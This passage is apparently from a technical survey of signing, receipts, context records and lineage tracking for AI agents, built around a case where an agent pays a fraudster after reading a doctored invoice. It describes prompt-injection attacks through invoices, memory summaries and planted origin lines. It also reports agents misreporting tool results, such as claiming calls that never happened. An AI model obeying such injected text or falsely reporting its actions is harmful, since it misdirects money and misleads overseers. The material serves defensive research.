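MCP doesn't require servers to sign their results. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the version of 28 July 2026 as the protocol's fifth specification release. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a recommendation that servers identify themselves in each result's metadata, but a server can write any name there. The release also standardizes how identifiers for tracing a request travel between systems. These help a company match log entries from different systems, but they don't authenticate anything. Signing could still be added later as an optional extension, since the new version provides a framework for extensions.

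WCA would conflict with a new caching feature. When an agent reads a document or other resource from a server, the result must now state how long software may reuse it and whether shared caches may store it. A cached reply contains the nonce from an earlier request, so WCA's layer would reject it. For content that many agents read, a signature with an expiry date and no nonce would be more practical.

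SEP-2787, a proposal for a "Tool Call Attestation", was under discussion before the July release, but the July changelog doesn't include it. In May, Vaara (2026) published a trial implementation that separates the agent planner's claims, the signer's assertions, and the values software computes from the request. The fields it lists describe the request, so a company would need another attestation for the result.

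Some developers add signatures without waiting for the protocol to change. In Vouched's *Audit trails*, the server signs a digest of the method, parameters and result, together with a nonce, and puts the signature in the result's metadata. Existing clients keep working because they ignore metadata they don't recognize. But they would also ignore a missing or invalid signature, so the company is protected only once its harness rejects unsigned results. Sharif's MCPS puts each MCP message in a signed envelope and also covers signed tool definitions.

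In *XAIP Receipts* (2026), the party that runs a call signs a record of it, and the caller can also sign that record. The caller's signature makes the record harder for the caller to dispute later. But according to the draft, two signatures don't establish that both parties observed every field, that the recorded execution was correct, or that the parties didn't collude.

### Receipts from a gateway

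A gateway can produce receipts even if the tool server signs nothing. protect-mcp uses the format in the Acta draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), which Farley revised in August. The format's main receipt records that the gateway applied a policy and allowed or refused a call. An "allow" receipt doesn't show that the tool ran, succeeded or returned anything. Showing any of this requires a second receipt after the tool finishes.

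Receipts can optionally include a digest of the tool's output. The same field can also hold the first 256 characters of the data, which is enough to include a name and an account number. This fits poorly with the draft's ban on raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts.

Receipts can form a hash chain, which reveals a deletion from the middle, but deleting the most recent receipts leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide. To detect deletions from the end, a verifier needs a signed record of how many receipts existed and the digest of the last one, stored where the operator can't change it.

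Acta also lets a gateway attach evidence from other parties, such as the bank's confirmation that an account belongs to a supplier. A verifier should treat this evidence as independent only after obtaining the bank's key from somewhere other than the receipt and establishing that the company doesn't control it. Otherwise, the company could create a key, call it the bank's and sign its own evidence. Even a genuine confirmation doesn't refer to a particular tool call, so the company could attach the same one to many payments. A WCA signature is harder to reuse because it covers the question and the nonce.

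These checks still depend on a trustworthy gateway. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a 29 July post for the Agentic AI Foundation, presents a way to reduce that dependence. Its gateway, cMCP, can run in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. The processor signs a statement that identifies the loaded code and policy. The gateway then allows, blocks or redacts each tool call and signs a record, which an outsider can check against the chip maker's published keys.

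With such a record, an insurer could verify that the company's approved policy was active during the bank check without trusting the company's administrators. But the insurer couldn't verify what happened at the vendor's server. Siddique explains that the evidence currently covers only the gateway, and that extending it to the tool server's response is future work.

The protection also assumes the attacker doesn't have physical access to the machine. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. That may be an acceptable risk if a cloud provider owns the machine, but less so if the company under investigation keeps it in its own building. cMCP has a software mode for machines without the special hardware, but in that mode an outsider has to trust the operator again.

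The gateway writes its records in a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The main fields in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) look like this:

```
subject:          [identifier for the payments agent]
model:            [provider, name, version]
runtime:          [processor type, digest of the loaded code]
policy:           sha256: b2c3..., enforced
data class:       confidential
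tool transcript:  sha256: d4e5..., 3 calls
```

By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session, so one digest covers the transcript of all three calls, and the company has to save the transcript itself. The company can instead configure cMCP to produce one record per call.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company where Siddique is a senior executive, had contributed TRACE to the foundation. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop TRACE. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller. It's unclear who will lead the technical work. The foundation named the Coalition for Secure AI as host in its announcement, but according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's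 *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

None of these formats is a finished standard:

| Design | Who signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| WCA | Data source | First version, 1 March 2026; expired 2 September 2026 |
| MCPS | Sender of each MCP message | Revised 21 August 2026; expires 22 February 2027 |
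| XAIP Receipts | Party that runs the call, optionally also the caller | Draft, June 2026 |
| Acta | Gateway or harness | Revised August 2026; expires 2 March 2027; several implementations, including protect-mcp |
| TRACE | Gateway in protected hardware | Draft version 0.1; developer preview |

### Checking an agent's claims against receipts

A model may misreport a correct tool result or describe a call that never happened. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested whether receipts can reveal such errors. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the harness runs each tool and creates a receipt containing digests of the input and output, the number of results, and extracted facts such as names and prices.

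The harness protects the receipt with an HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt. But anyone who can check an HMAC also has the key needed to create one, so these receipts suit a company's internal checks better than a dispute with its bank.

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It labels each factual claim in its answer with a category, such as direct tool output, an inference, or a statement from an outside source, and cites the receipt that supports it. If the model writes that a supplier has five unpaid invoices and the receipt shows three results, the software flags the claim. A claim that nothing was found requires a receipt with zero results. For an inference, the software checks only that the underlying facts appear in the receipt. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the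 labels. The software treated responses without them as entirely unsupported.

Basu's benchmark contains 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 are correct and 1,200 contain an inserted error, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
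| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms in 4% of correct scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a small classifier based on features of the response, detected 68% of errors and raised false alarms in 10% of correct scenarios. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers detected 45% of errors.

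The advantage over these methods is large, but the paper has some inconsistencies. It reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average of the six rates above is 87.2%. It also states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the receipt format it shows leaves that number and the extracted facts out of the signed data. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change both the number and the facts, and the software would detect the change only if it compared them with the original output. Basu also notes that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

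A follow-up from November 2026 included live tool calls. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that runs as a separate process between the harness and each MCP server and signs a receipt for every call. The software distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls that failed, calls the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. A model might report "payment sent" after any of these. A small language model on an ordinary processor finds sentences that claim a completed action, and the software looks for a matching receipt from a successful call.

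On 250 stored examples, the system caught 96.7% of unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 10.2% of sound responses. In 60 live examples, it caught 25 of the 26 responses with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Six of those false alarms involved unfamiliar tool names, and seven involved sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell accepts these false alarms because they only make the model try its answer again. That is reasonable as long as the retry doesn't also repeat the payment.

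Removing the receipts lowered accuracy on the live examples from 77% to 58%. A much larger model acting as judge scored 80%, but with only 60 examples, the 3-point difference from 77% could easily be due to chance.

Neither system would have caught the problem in the invoice case. If the agent reported that the invoice described the new bank details as approved, its claim would have matched the tool's output. Maxwell also warns that a server can falsely report success and still get a validly signed receipt. For payments, the company can at least compare the receipts with its bank statement.

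## Writing one verifiable record of everything in the context

Suppose the invoice company signs its prompts and skills, keeps proofs for its documents and collects a receipt for each tool call. After the loss, it can show that its agent read the doctored invoice and paid the supplier on Tuesday, but not that the invoice was in the context window when the model requested the payment. The company would hold the same attestations if the agent had read the invoice during one task and made the payment during another.

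Designs that record each item separately leave this gap. Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* defines a record for each piece of data, with its source, its digest and the decision an agent used it for. In Microsoft's example, each record also names one parent, so a reader can trace a customer's data back to the question that prompted the lookup. But a model's answer usually depends on many items, and one parent can't represent them all. Microsoft already ships the audit log that holds these records, but linking them is only planned.

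*ContextNest* (2026) describes a store of approved documents that writes an audit record, including the document's version, whenever an agent accesses a document. This record shows what the agent fetched, but before a later model call the harness may have shortened the document or dropped it to make room.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested their recorder, which writes an entry each time the harness moves text, such as when it assembles a context or saves a memory. They inserted faults into 120 agent tasks, 20 for each of six kinds of fault. The full records were enough to identify the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the tasks, compared with 48.3% for records without the fields that link pieces of text to each other and 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They chose faults that the recorder's fields were designed to expose, so real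 incidents would probably be harder to trace.

### Building the record just before the call

A context record closes the gap because one signature covers the whole list of what the harness sent. The harness should write it at the last possible moment:

1. Finish every insertion, deletion and edit, and convert the request to the exact bytes that will go to the model provider.
2. Compute the digest of those bytes.
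3. List the items in order, each with its length, digest and origin, and a reference to any attestation that supports the origin.
4. Note what the harness shortened or left out, and why.
5. Identify the templates and the values inserted into them.
6. Add the model settings.
7. Add the digest of the previous record.
8. Sign the record, save the items and send the bytes from step 1.

The harness should fill in the origins from its own record of which tool call returned which text, because the text itself can include a false origin. For example, an invoice can contain the words "Source: verified supplier database". Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that requested it stopped this attack.

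Templates are the fixed text into which the harness inserts items. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording digests of the prompt template and the chat template, which adds the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. It also recommends fixing the exact versions of the model and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. These details let someone repeat the call under similar conditions, but an exact replay may also require the server's cache history and random states.

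The harness's version number doesn't identify the templates in use. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that Claude Code version 2.1.312 contains eight prompts for summarizing long conversations. A remote setting determines which one the program uses, so two people with the same version could get different summaries in their contexts.

An agent's records don't always form a single chain, because users edit earlier messages and harnesses retry failed steps, so a new record may continue from one several steps back. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for chat services. Each question-and-answer pair contains the digest of the pair it follows, so a conversation can branch. The latest digest of every branch goes into a Merkle tree, and both the user and the service sign the tree's root, which covers the whole account. Without such a root, an operator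 could delete an entire branch, such as the attempt in which the agent paid the wrong recipient, and the remaining branch would still look valid. In a test with 21 KB of text, the added data increased storage by 0.9%.

It is better for the harness to sign the record before sending the request. If it signed afterwards and crashed during the call, there would be no record of a context that the model had already received. The model's answer doesn't exist yet when the record is signed, but it normally becomes part of the next context, so it can go into the next record as an ordinary item. The last answer of a task has no next context, so it needs a short closing record.

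Shah and Kathrotia's recorder typically took 12.5 microseconds to write an entry recording the assembly of a context. These entries averaged 499 bytes, although a context with hundreds of items would need a longer list.

### The invoice payment as a context record

In a worked version of the invoice case, an employee types "Prepare this week's payments". The harness loads its system prompt and a skill that contains the company's payment rules. It retrieves a supplier's invoice from the shared folder and looks up the supplier's bank details in the company's database. Then it calls the model, which can use one tool, make_payment. The record of that call could look like this:

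```
CONTEXT RECORD 1      accounts harness, 2026-12-01 09:14:07 UTC
request sent:         19,900 bytes, sha256: 44f9...
previous record:      none, first call of this task
model requested:      [provider, model name and version], randomness 0
template:             payments-v12, sha256: 6b0d...

   item                 bytes  sha256   origin             evidence
1  system prompt        6,200  3ad0...  prompt repository  pipeline's signature
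2  payment skill        7,900  8f1b...  internal plugins   signature, matches pin
3  make_payment tool      640  27c6...  vendor's server    signature, matches pin
4  user request            28  d7e4...  employee's login   harness's observation
5  invoice text         4,000  f2a8...  shared folder      NONE
6  bank details           310  e812...  supplier database  gateway receipt

left out:             last 1,150 bytes of invoice text (length limit)
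signature:            [accounts harness's key]
```

Item 5 is unattested. The harness signed the whole record, so the company has evidence that these 4,000 bytes were in the request. But nobody has vouched for where the file came from, and "shared folder" is only where the harness found it. The harness should write "none" in such cases, because an empty field could also mean that the recorder had failed. It should never omit the item, because a record with only the five well-supported items would look cleaner to an auditor but hide the one that mattered most.

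Anyone with the template and the saved items can check that the list is complete by rebuilding the request and comparing its digest with 44f9.... The six items total 19,078 bytes. The other 822 bytes in the request come from the template, the settings and the extra characters JSON uses to write line breaks and quotation marks. Catching a dishonest harness would still require the model provider as a second witness.

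The note about omitted text can prevent a wrong conclusion. Suppose the omitted end of the invoice contained the supplier's standard warning that it never announces new bank details on an invoice. An employee who later opened the PDF would see the warning and wonder why the agent had ignored it. The note shows that the model never received it. The shortened text also needs its own digest.

The model responds to this context with a request to pay. The tool returns a confirmation, and the harness calls the model again so that it can report to the employee. The second record only has to list what is new:

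```
CONTEXT RECORD 2      accounts harness, 2026-12-01 09:14:15 UTC
request sent:         20,450 bytes, sha256: a6d2...
previous record:      sha256: b95e...
model and template:   unchanged
items 1 to 6:         unchanged

7  payment request        220  91c4...  model's answer     harness's observation
8  payment confirmation   180  0c3f...  vendor's server    gateway receipt

signature:            [accounts harness's key]
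```

The second record contains the payment request and the digest of the first record, so an investigator can see which six items the harness had sent when the model produced that request.

### Storing each item once

Each call repeats nearly everything from the call before it, so saving every request whole is wasteful. Take a task with 40 calls, where the first context has 10,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000. Saving every context whole requires

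40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000 tokens.

If the harness saves each item once and cites it by digest, it needs only as much text as the last context contains:

10,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 88,000 tokens.

That is about 22 times less. The advantage grows as the task gets longer, because the first total rises roughly with the square of the number of calls. For 80 calls, the totals are 7,120,000 and 168,000 tokens, which differ by a factor of 42.

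The records also take up space. If the first record lists six items and each later call adds two, 40 complete lists contain 1,800 entries. At 100 bytes per entry, that is 180 KB, about half as much as the text itself. Listing only the new items, as in the second record above, takes 84 entries, or about 8 KB. But a checker must then read all the earlier records to reconstruct the complete list for a late call, so writing a complete list every ten calls or so is a reasonable compromise.

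These savings depend on the items staying exactly the same. A harness that inserts the current time into a 3,000-token system prompt creates a new item with every call. Over 40 calls, that adds 117,000 tokens and more than doubles the total. Storing the template and the time separately avoids the problem.

Recording agents that work from screenshots takes far more storage. Nobody can capture a changing screen again later, so the company has to keep the original images. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the images for a thousand recorded steps would take hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the records alone.

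### Two formats for signed session logs

Two formats from 2026 cover part of what a context record needs. Both describe an agent's whole session, so they are closer to transcripts.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format of the same name that links an outcome, usually a code change, to the agent sessions that produced it. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software registries. Software attached to the harness logs each session. When somebody commits the code, the software uploads the logs to a registry and signs an in-toto Statement in a DSSE envelope. The Statement's subject is the commit, and its predicate lists each log's digest. Before the code reaches production, a gate checks the signature and digests and applies the policies of the company deploying the code.

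A valid statement in this format could omit everything in the context window. It must give the harness, its version, an accountable owner, the type of process, the result, and the start and end times. The models, the tools, the "context artifacts" (policies, guidelines and other inputs) and the digests of those artifacts are optional. Session logs are also optional in the general format, but the version for code development requires at least one.

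The published example has gaps of this kind. Its session log contains a request to read a file of development guidelines but no result, so there is no record of the text that came back. The signed statement lists a guidelines file with a digest, but that file is in the company's registry, while the agent read a copy on the developer's machine. A reader can't tell from these records whether the two copies matched. The log also lists the SHA-256 digest of an empty file for the newly written source file. Kainan and Hershman explain that the examples only illustrate the format and don't come from a deployment. They describe the system's components but don't report running them.

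The second format is an Internet-Draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026). It stores a session as an ordered list of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. The harness signs the record with COSE, a signing standard for compact binary data. COSE does roughly what DSSE does for in-toto. Birkholz and colleagues published the first version in February and revised it on 31 August.

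| Part of a context record | Agentic Process Evidence | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ordered events in each session log | Ordered entries |
| Items in one particular call | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Text of each item | In the session log, as far as the harness can capture it | In the entries, but optional for messages |
| Digest of each item | Optional, for context artifacts | No dedicated field for conversation entries |
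| Tool definitions | Tool names, with optional versions | No dedicated field |
| Omitted text | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Model | Optional, with separate fields for the requested and actual model | Required |
| Signature | DSSE | COSE |

The IETF draft has only two kinds of message, "user" and "assistant". It counts system prompts as user input, so without an extra field a checker couldn't distinguish the company's standing instructions from the employee's request.

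The draft's envelope also has a weakness, because it puts a summary of the record, including the session's identifier and times, in a header that the signature doesn't cover. The summary lets software sort records without opening them, but somebody could change the date in a genuine record's summary without invalidating the signature. A checker should take these details from the signed content and use the summary only for searching.

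The first two shared gaps in the table are the most serious for the invoice company. The log of a two-hour session might contain the invoice near the beginning, but the harness could have dropped it from the context long before the payment. Both formats accept extra fields, so the company could write a context record for each call and store its digest in the session log as an event. Other companies' software could interpret that event only if everyone agreed on its name and meaning.

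A later draft on the IETF site combines these session records with vCon, a format for recording conversations between people. That could be useful if an employee had approved the payment by phone.

### Edits, encodings and hidden text

A record is wrong if the harness computes the digest before other programs finish changing the request. For example, a second plugin may replace account numbers with asterisks after the recorder plugin runs, or a gateway may add the company's safety instructions on the way to the provider. The company then has a valid signature for a request that the provider never received. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. Their draft requires the harness to sign after the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints. When a task can run for hours and move money, every model call should be a checkpoint. The last program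 to handle the request should also recompute the digest and refuse to send anything that doesn't match the record.

Ambiguous encoding can give one signed record two meanings. JSON programs disagree about what to do when a field occurs twice:

```
{"item": "invoice text", "origin": "shared folder", "origin": "supplier database"}
```

When a JSON record contains the same field twice, some programs use the first value, others use the last, and some reject the data. The company's software could therefore display "supplier database" while the bank's displays "shared folder", and the signature would be valid for both. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for signing an agent's memories, uses canonical CBOR, a binary counterpart to the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. A company that prefers JSON should at least reject duplicate fields. File names also need care, because a sender could put a line break in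 one to add a false row to the readable version of the record.

Digests can reveal short items. If a database reply is predictable except for an eight-digit account number, anyone who sees the digest can try all 100 million possibilities on an ordinary computer. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using HMACs for sensitive fields, but outsiders can't compare these with the plain digests in other attestations.

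For images, the harness should compute the digest after any resizing or compression, because the model receives the altered copy. If the request contains only an image's web address, the provider downloads the image's bytes and the harness never receives them. The harness can avoid this by downloading the image itself and sending the data.

Text that the provider adds is harder to deal with. A provider may put its own instructions before the system prompt or run a web search during the call. It may also keep earlier messages on its servers, so the harness sends only the newest one. The harness can't record what it never receives, but it can mark the record as incomplete whenever it uses such a feature.

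Text that is no longer in the request can still influence a model server because, to save work, servers keep intermediate results from text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept these results from a step that the harness had abandoned and no longer included in the request. The saved results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding them fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that maintain a long session, and less with ordinary caches that match exact text. They recommend recording the server's session and cache identifiers after the harness returns to an earlier step, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal them.

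### Calls that bypass the recorder

A recorder may also miss entire calls. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 93 days of transcripts kept by four coding agents with the log of the gateway that was supposed to record their requests. The transcripts contained 6,775 requests, but only 91 had passed through the gateway. The other 98.7% used subscription accounts, which bypassed it. The figure comes from one small group with 51 sessions, so it may be very different elsewhere. But subscription login is a common default for Claude Code and Codex, and a company that relied on its gateway's log might not notice the missing requests.

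The two sources also differed on which model had answered. In a controlled test of 60 requests, the transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the agent had requested, but the gateway had sent all 60 to MiniMax-M2.7. A context record should therefore include the model the harness requested, and the next record should add the model the gateway or provider reported using.

Matching two such logs afterwards is unreliable. Hou and colleagues' program pairs entries that have similar times and the same model name and token count. They haven't measured how often it makes mistakes. As described, the program would fail to match the 60 requests above because the model names differ. Matching would be easier if the harness gave each request a random identifier and every system that handles the request recorded it.

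Kainan and Hershman compare recording with hooks inside the harness to recording with a proxy on the network path. Hooks can capture prompts, tool calls and replies, but only if the harness reports them. A proxy doesn't rely on the harness to report anything, but it misses any traffic that takes another route. They argue that a missing session shouldn't count as a pass with either method.

The company can make bypassing the recorder harder by giving the model provider's credentials only to the recorder, so that other programs can't call the model on the company's account. It can also compare the number of context records with the number of requests on the provider's usage statement. Neither measure would detect an agent that ran a script to consult another company's model under a different account. Shah and Kathrotia leave such unlogged channels as an open problem. The payment tool can refuse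 any request without a valid context record, so a call that bypassed the recorder couldn't move money through that tool.

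## Tracing origin through summaries, memory and other agents

A context record can list every item correctly and still omit where the information came from. Suppose the mail agent reads the doctored invoice on Monday and saves the note "Supplier's new bank details approved". The harness signs the note, as it signs everything the agent saves. On Tuesday the payments agent loads the note, and the context record gives its origin as "company memory", with a valid signature as evidence. That entry is accurate, but the invoice doesn't appear in the record. The note also looks better supported than the invoice would have, because the invoice had no attestation.

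The signature shows who wrote the note, while the company needs to know what the agent made it from. That information is the note's lineage, the links from a derived item back to its sources. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a design for erasing agent memories, defines it precisely. A source is something the agent received, such as an email or a tool result. A derived object is something the agent wrote from other objects, which are its parents. An object's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. If Φ is a set of suspect items, the items it may have affected are

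Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

which means the suspect items themselves and every object with at least one of them among its ancestors. If the note went into a weekly supplier report, and the payments agent relied on that report, the set for the invoice contains the invoice, the note, the report and the payment request. Without the link from the note to the invoice, it contains only the invoice.

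Many agents have a model condense what they read into short memories instead of storing the original, and attackers can exploit the missing link to the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that condensing can remove the suspicious wording and the source while keeping the part that triggers an action. When Qwen2.5-14B condensed the memories, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of artificial cases. In other cases, derived from agent traces, 51.8% of attacks still succeeded after a filter had screened the content. The paper proposes that a memory should never gain authority when a model rewrites it. The memory could still inform the agent, but it couldn't authorize a payment by itself.

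### How MemLineage passes distrust along

*MemLineage*, from May 2026, puts a similar principle into signed records. For the note, an entry might look like this:

```
content:         "Supplier's new bank details approved"
writer:          mail agent
context:         sha256: 18c4...
parents:         invoice text, weight 0.9
                 supplier's contact record, weight 0.2
trust level:     3 (external)
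signature:       [mail agent's key]
```

The signature covers all the other fields, so relabeling the entry later would invalidate the signature. Each entry also goes into a Merkle-tree log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, so the deletion is visible.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, with two levels between them for derived entries. Each weight, from 0 to 1, estimates how much a parent influenced the new entry. The software then computes

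trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Higher numbers mean less trust, so an entry takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents. The invoice text has level 3 and a strong link, so the note gets level 3. A summary of the note would inherit that level in the same way, and so would a summary of the summary. The distrust therefore persists across any number of summaries and sessions, but only if every link in the chain is above the threshold.

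When an agent loads a memory, the software checks the memory's signature and log entry and places its trust label beside the text. Before a sensitive action, a gate checks whether the action relies on an untrusted memory. For example, the agent could still use an untrusted note about an invoice to answer a question, but the gate would stop a payment based on that note.

### What the tests found

The main test compared three defenses against three attacks on an agent's memory:

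| Attack | No defense | Signatures alone | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's entry, signed with an unregistered key | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A poisoned entry that the agent's own key signed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The agent's summary of an untrusted document | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are attack success rates. Signatures stopped only the attacker who lacked a registered key, and made no difference once the agent's own software signed the attacker's content.

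Each figure is the outcome of a fixed script with no language model involved, so a thousand repetitions gave identical results. The test therefore confirms that the software follows its own rule, but it can't show how often a real attack would succeed. MemLineage also allowed all four harmless tasks in the script. A cruder defense that withheld memories from the agent stopped the three attacks but also blocked the harmless tasks.

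In a small trial with live models, the agent summarized an outside vendor's document into memory in one session. In a later session, it retrieved only the summary and proposed an action. With no defense, GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials (25%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 47%). With MemLineage, the call went through in 0 of 20 (0% to 16%). For GPT-5.4 mini, the results were 2 of 10 with no defense (6% to 51%) and 0 of 10 with MemLineage (0% to 28%). GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its trials don't show whether MemLineage works. These results are encouraging, but the trials were few enough that MemLineage could still fail one time in ten with either model.

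The researchers also tested six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. With the benchmark's ordinary attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in one of the six pairs without MemLineage and in none with it. To make the agent easier to attack, the researchers then had it treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions. The attack succeeded in all six pairs both with no defense and with signatures alone, but in none with any version of MemLineage.

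AgentDojo has no memory that persists between sessions, so the banking tests covered only the gate, not the tracing of summaries. Blocking the attack didn't ensure that the agent finished its work. The gullible agent completed the user's task in two of six pairs when the defense only refused suspicious calls, the same as with no defense. It completed four when the defense replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones. But those trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real company would need another reliable source.

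### When a long chain loses its label

In the main test, MemLineage treated every retrieved item as a parent with a weight of 1. It can also ask a second model to judge how much each item influenced the new entry. The researchers simulated such a judge with a script in which the weight falls by 30% at each step. For the link at step K, the weight is

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

This gives 0.9 at the first step and 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, at the fifth. The table shows whether the invoice's untrusted label would reach the newest summary.

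| Summaries in the chain | Weight of the last link | Label survives at τ = 0.10 | At τ = 0.30 | At τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

A higher threshold makes the system less strict because it ignores more links. An operator who tested only one summary might choose 0.50 and lose the label at the third summary.

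For chains of five steps, *MemLineage* recommends a threshold of 0.10, although the formula allows anything below about 0.216. The researchers tested 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and higher values, and 0.10 was the highest of these that preserved the label at step five. A threshold of 0.20 would also work on this schedule, but with little room for error. At 0.10 the label would survive a seventh summary, where the weight is 0.106, and disappear at the eighth, where it is 0.074.

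Losing the label is serious because an entry with no strong parent is trusted by default. After enough rewriting, the attacker's claim would have the same standing as the user's own words. An operator can make "untrusted" the default instead, but this causes more false alarms. When the software can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight, which *MemLineage* describes as the safe response. But under the current default, an entry becomes trusted if all its parents get low weights, so a network failure could make the doctored invoice's note trusted.

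A real judge's scores would be less orderly than the script's. A judge that gave 0.9, then 0.05, then 0.8 would lose the label at the second step. A real judge also has to read the attacker's text, which might include a claim that the invoice had no bearing on the summary. The software quotes this text as data and instructs the judge not to follow any commands in it, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers didn't measure a real judge's errors.

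Two scripted attacks got around the default settings. In one, the agent saved an entry without naming its untrusted parent. In the other, the untrusted parent's weight fell to 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30. Stricter settings stopped both attacks, but the setting that refused sensitive actions based on memories with no named parent also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

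### Three ways to identify the parents

*RTBAS* (2025) reports measured error rates for a system that asks the user to confirm a tool call if it depends on private data. Like lineage, this requires judging which items in the context an output depends on. The researchers wrote 37 test cases involving payments, flights and shopping.

| Method | Needless confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
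| Treat everything in the context as a parent | 29.7% | 0% |
| Ask another model | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Use attention | 16.2% | 10.8% |

With so few cases, the gap between 8.1% and 16.2% is only three cases.

Treating everything as a parent misses nothing that was in the context, but it spreads distrust quickly. If 5% of an agent's items are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 items at random, the share of summaries with at least one untrusted parent is

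1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Summaries of those summaries would nearly all be untrusted. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), when an agent merged trusted and untrusted entries, the user's own statements became untrusted, so a model that respected the labels asked for the same details again. Keeping a user's statements in separate entries would avoid some of this.

Attention is how a model weighs earlier text as it produces each new word. *RTBAS* trained a small classifier to infer parents from these weights, and it was right 81% of the time on test data. The method needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, so *RTBAS* took the weights from a small open model, Phi-3-Mini, while GPT-4o performed the tasks. *MemLineage* also includes an attention method but leaves measuring it to later work. *AttnTrace* (2025) found that a more refined use of attention traced prompt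 injections more accurately than simply averaging the weights. It also warns against asking a model to cite its own sources, because injected text can make the model cite the wrong ones.

*RTBAS* limits the harm from a wrong choice by identifying the relevant items before the model writes anything, then hiding every item whose label is more restrictive than theirs. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that the invoice is irrelevant and selects only trusted items. The harness removes the invoice, so the model can't repeat its claim. The answer may be less useful, but its trust label is still correct. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, this roughly doubled the average running time, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention and 9.7 with a judge. The protection also depends on correct labels at the start. In one AgentDojo case, the system didn't track a possible injection in text that counted as the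 user's own.

A company can also reconstruct the links later from an agent's logs. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that looks for similar meaning as well as matching words. If it finds neither, it tests whether the action depended on the source. In 400 test scenarios, half of which involved untrusted content reaching or influencing a sensitive action, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases. A baseline that looked mainly for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 cases, making it about as accurate as random guessing. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the baseline, because it flagged nothing in 4 of the 20 agent frameworks, which account for 40 of its misses. Seven of NeuroTaint's misses involved repeated rewriting, and two involved reuse in a later session or by another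 agent.

*LMLineage* (2026) estimates the origins of individual sentences. In one example, it attributes 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. Such figures would help an investigator find the right passage quickly, but because they are estimates, the record should also name the method that produced them.

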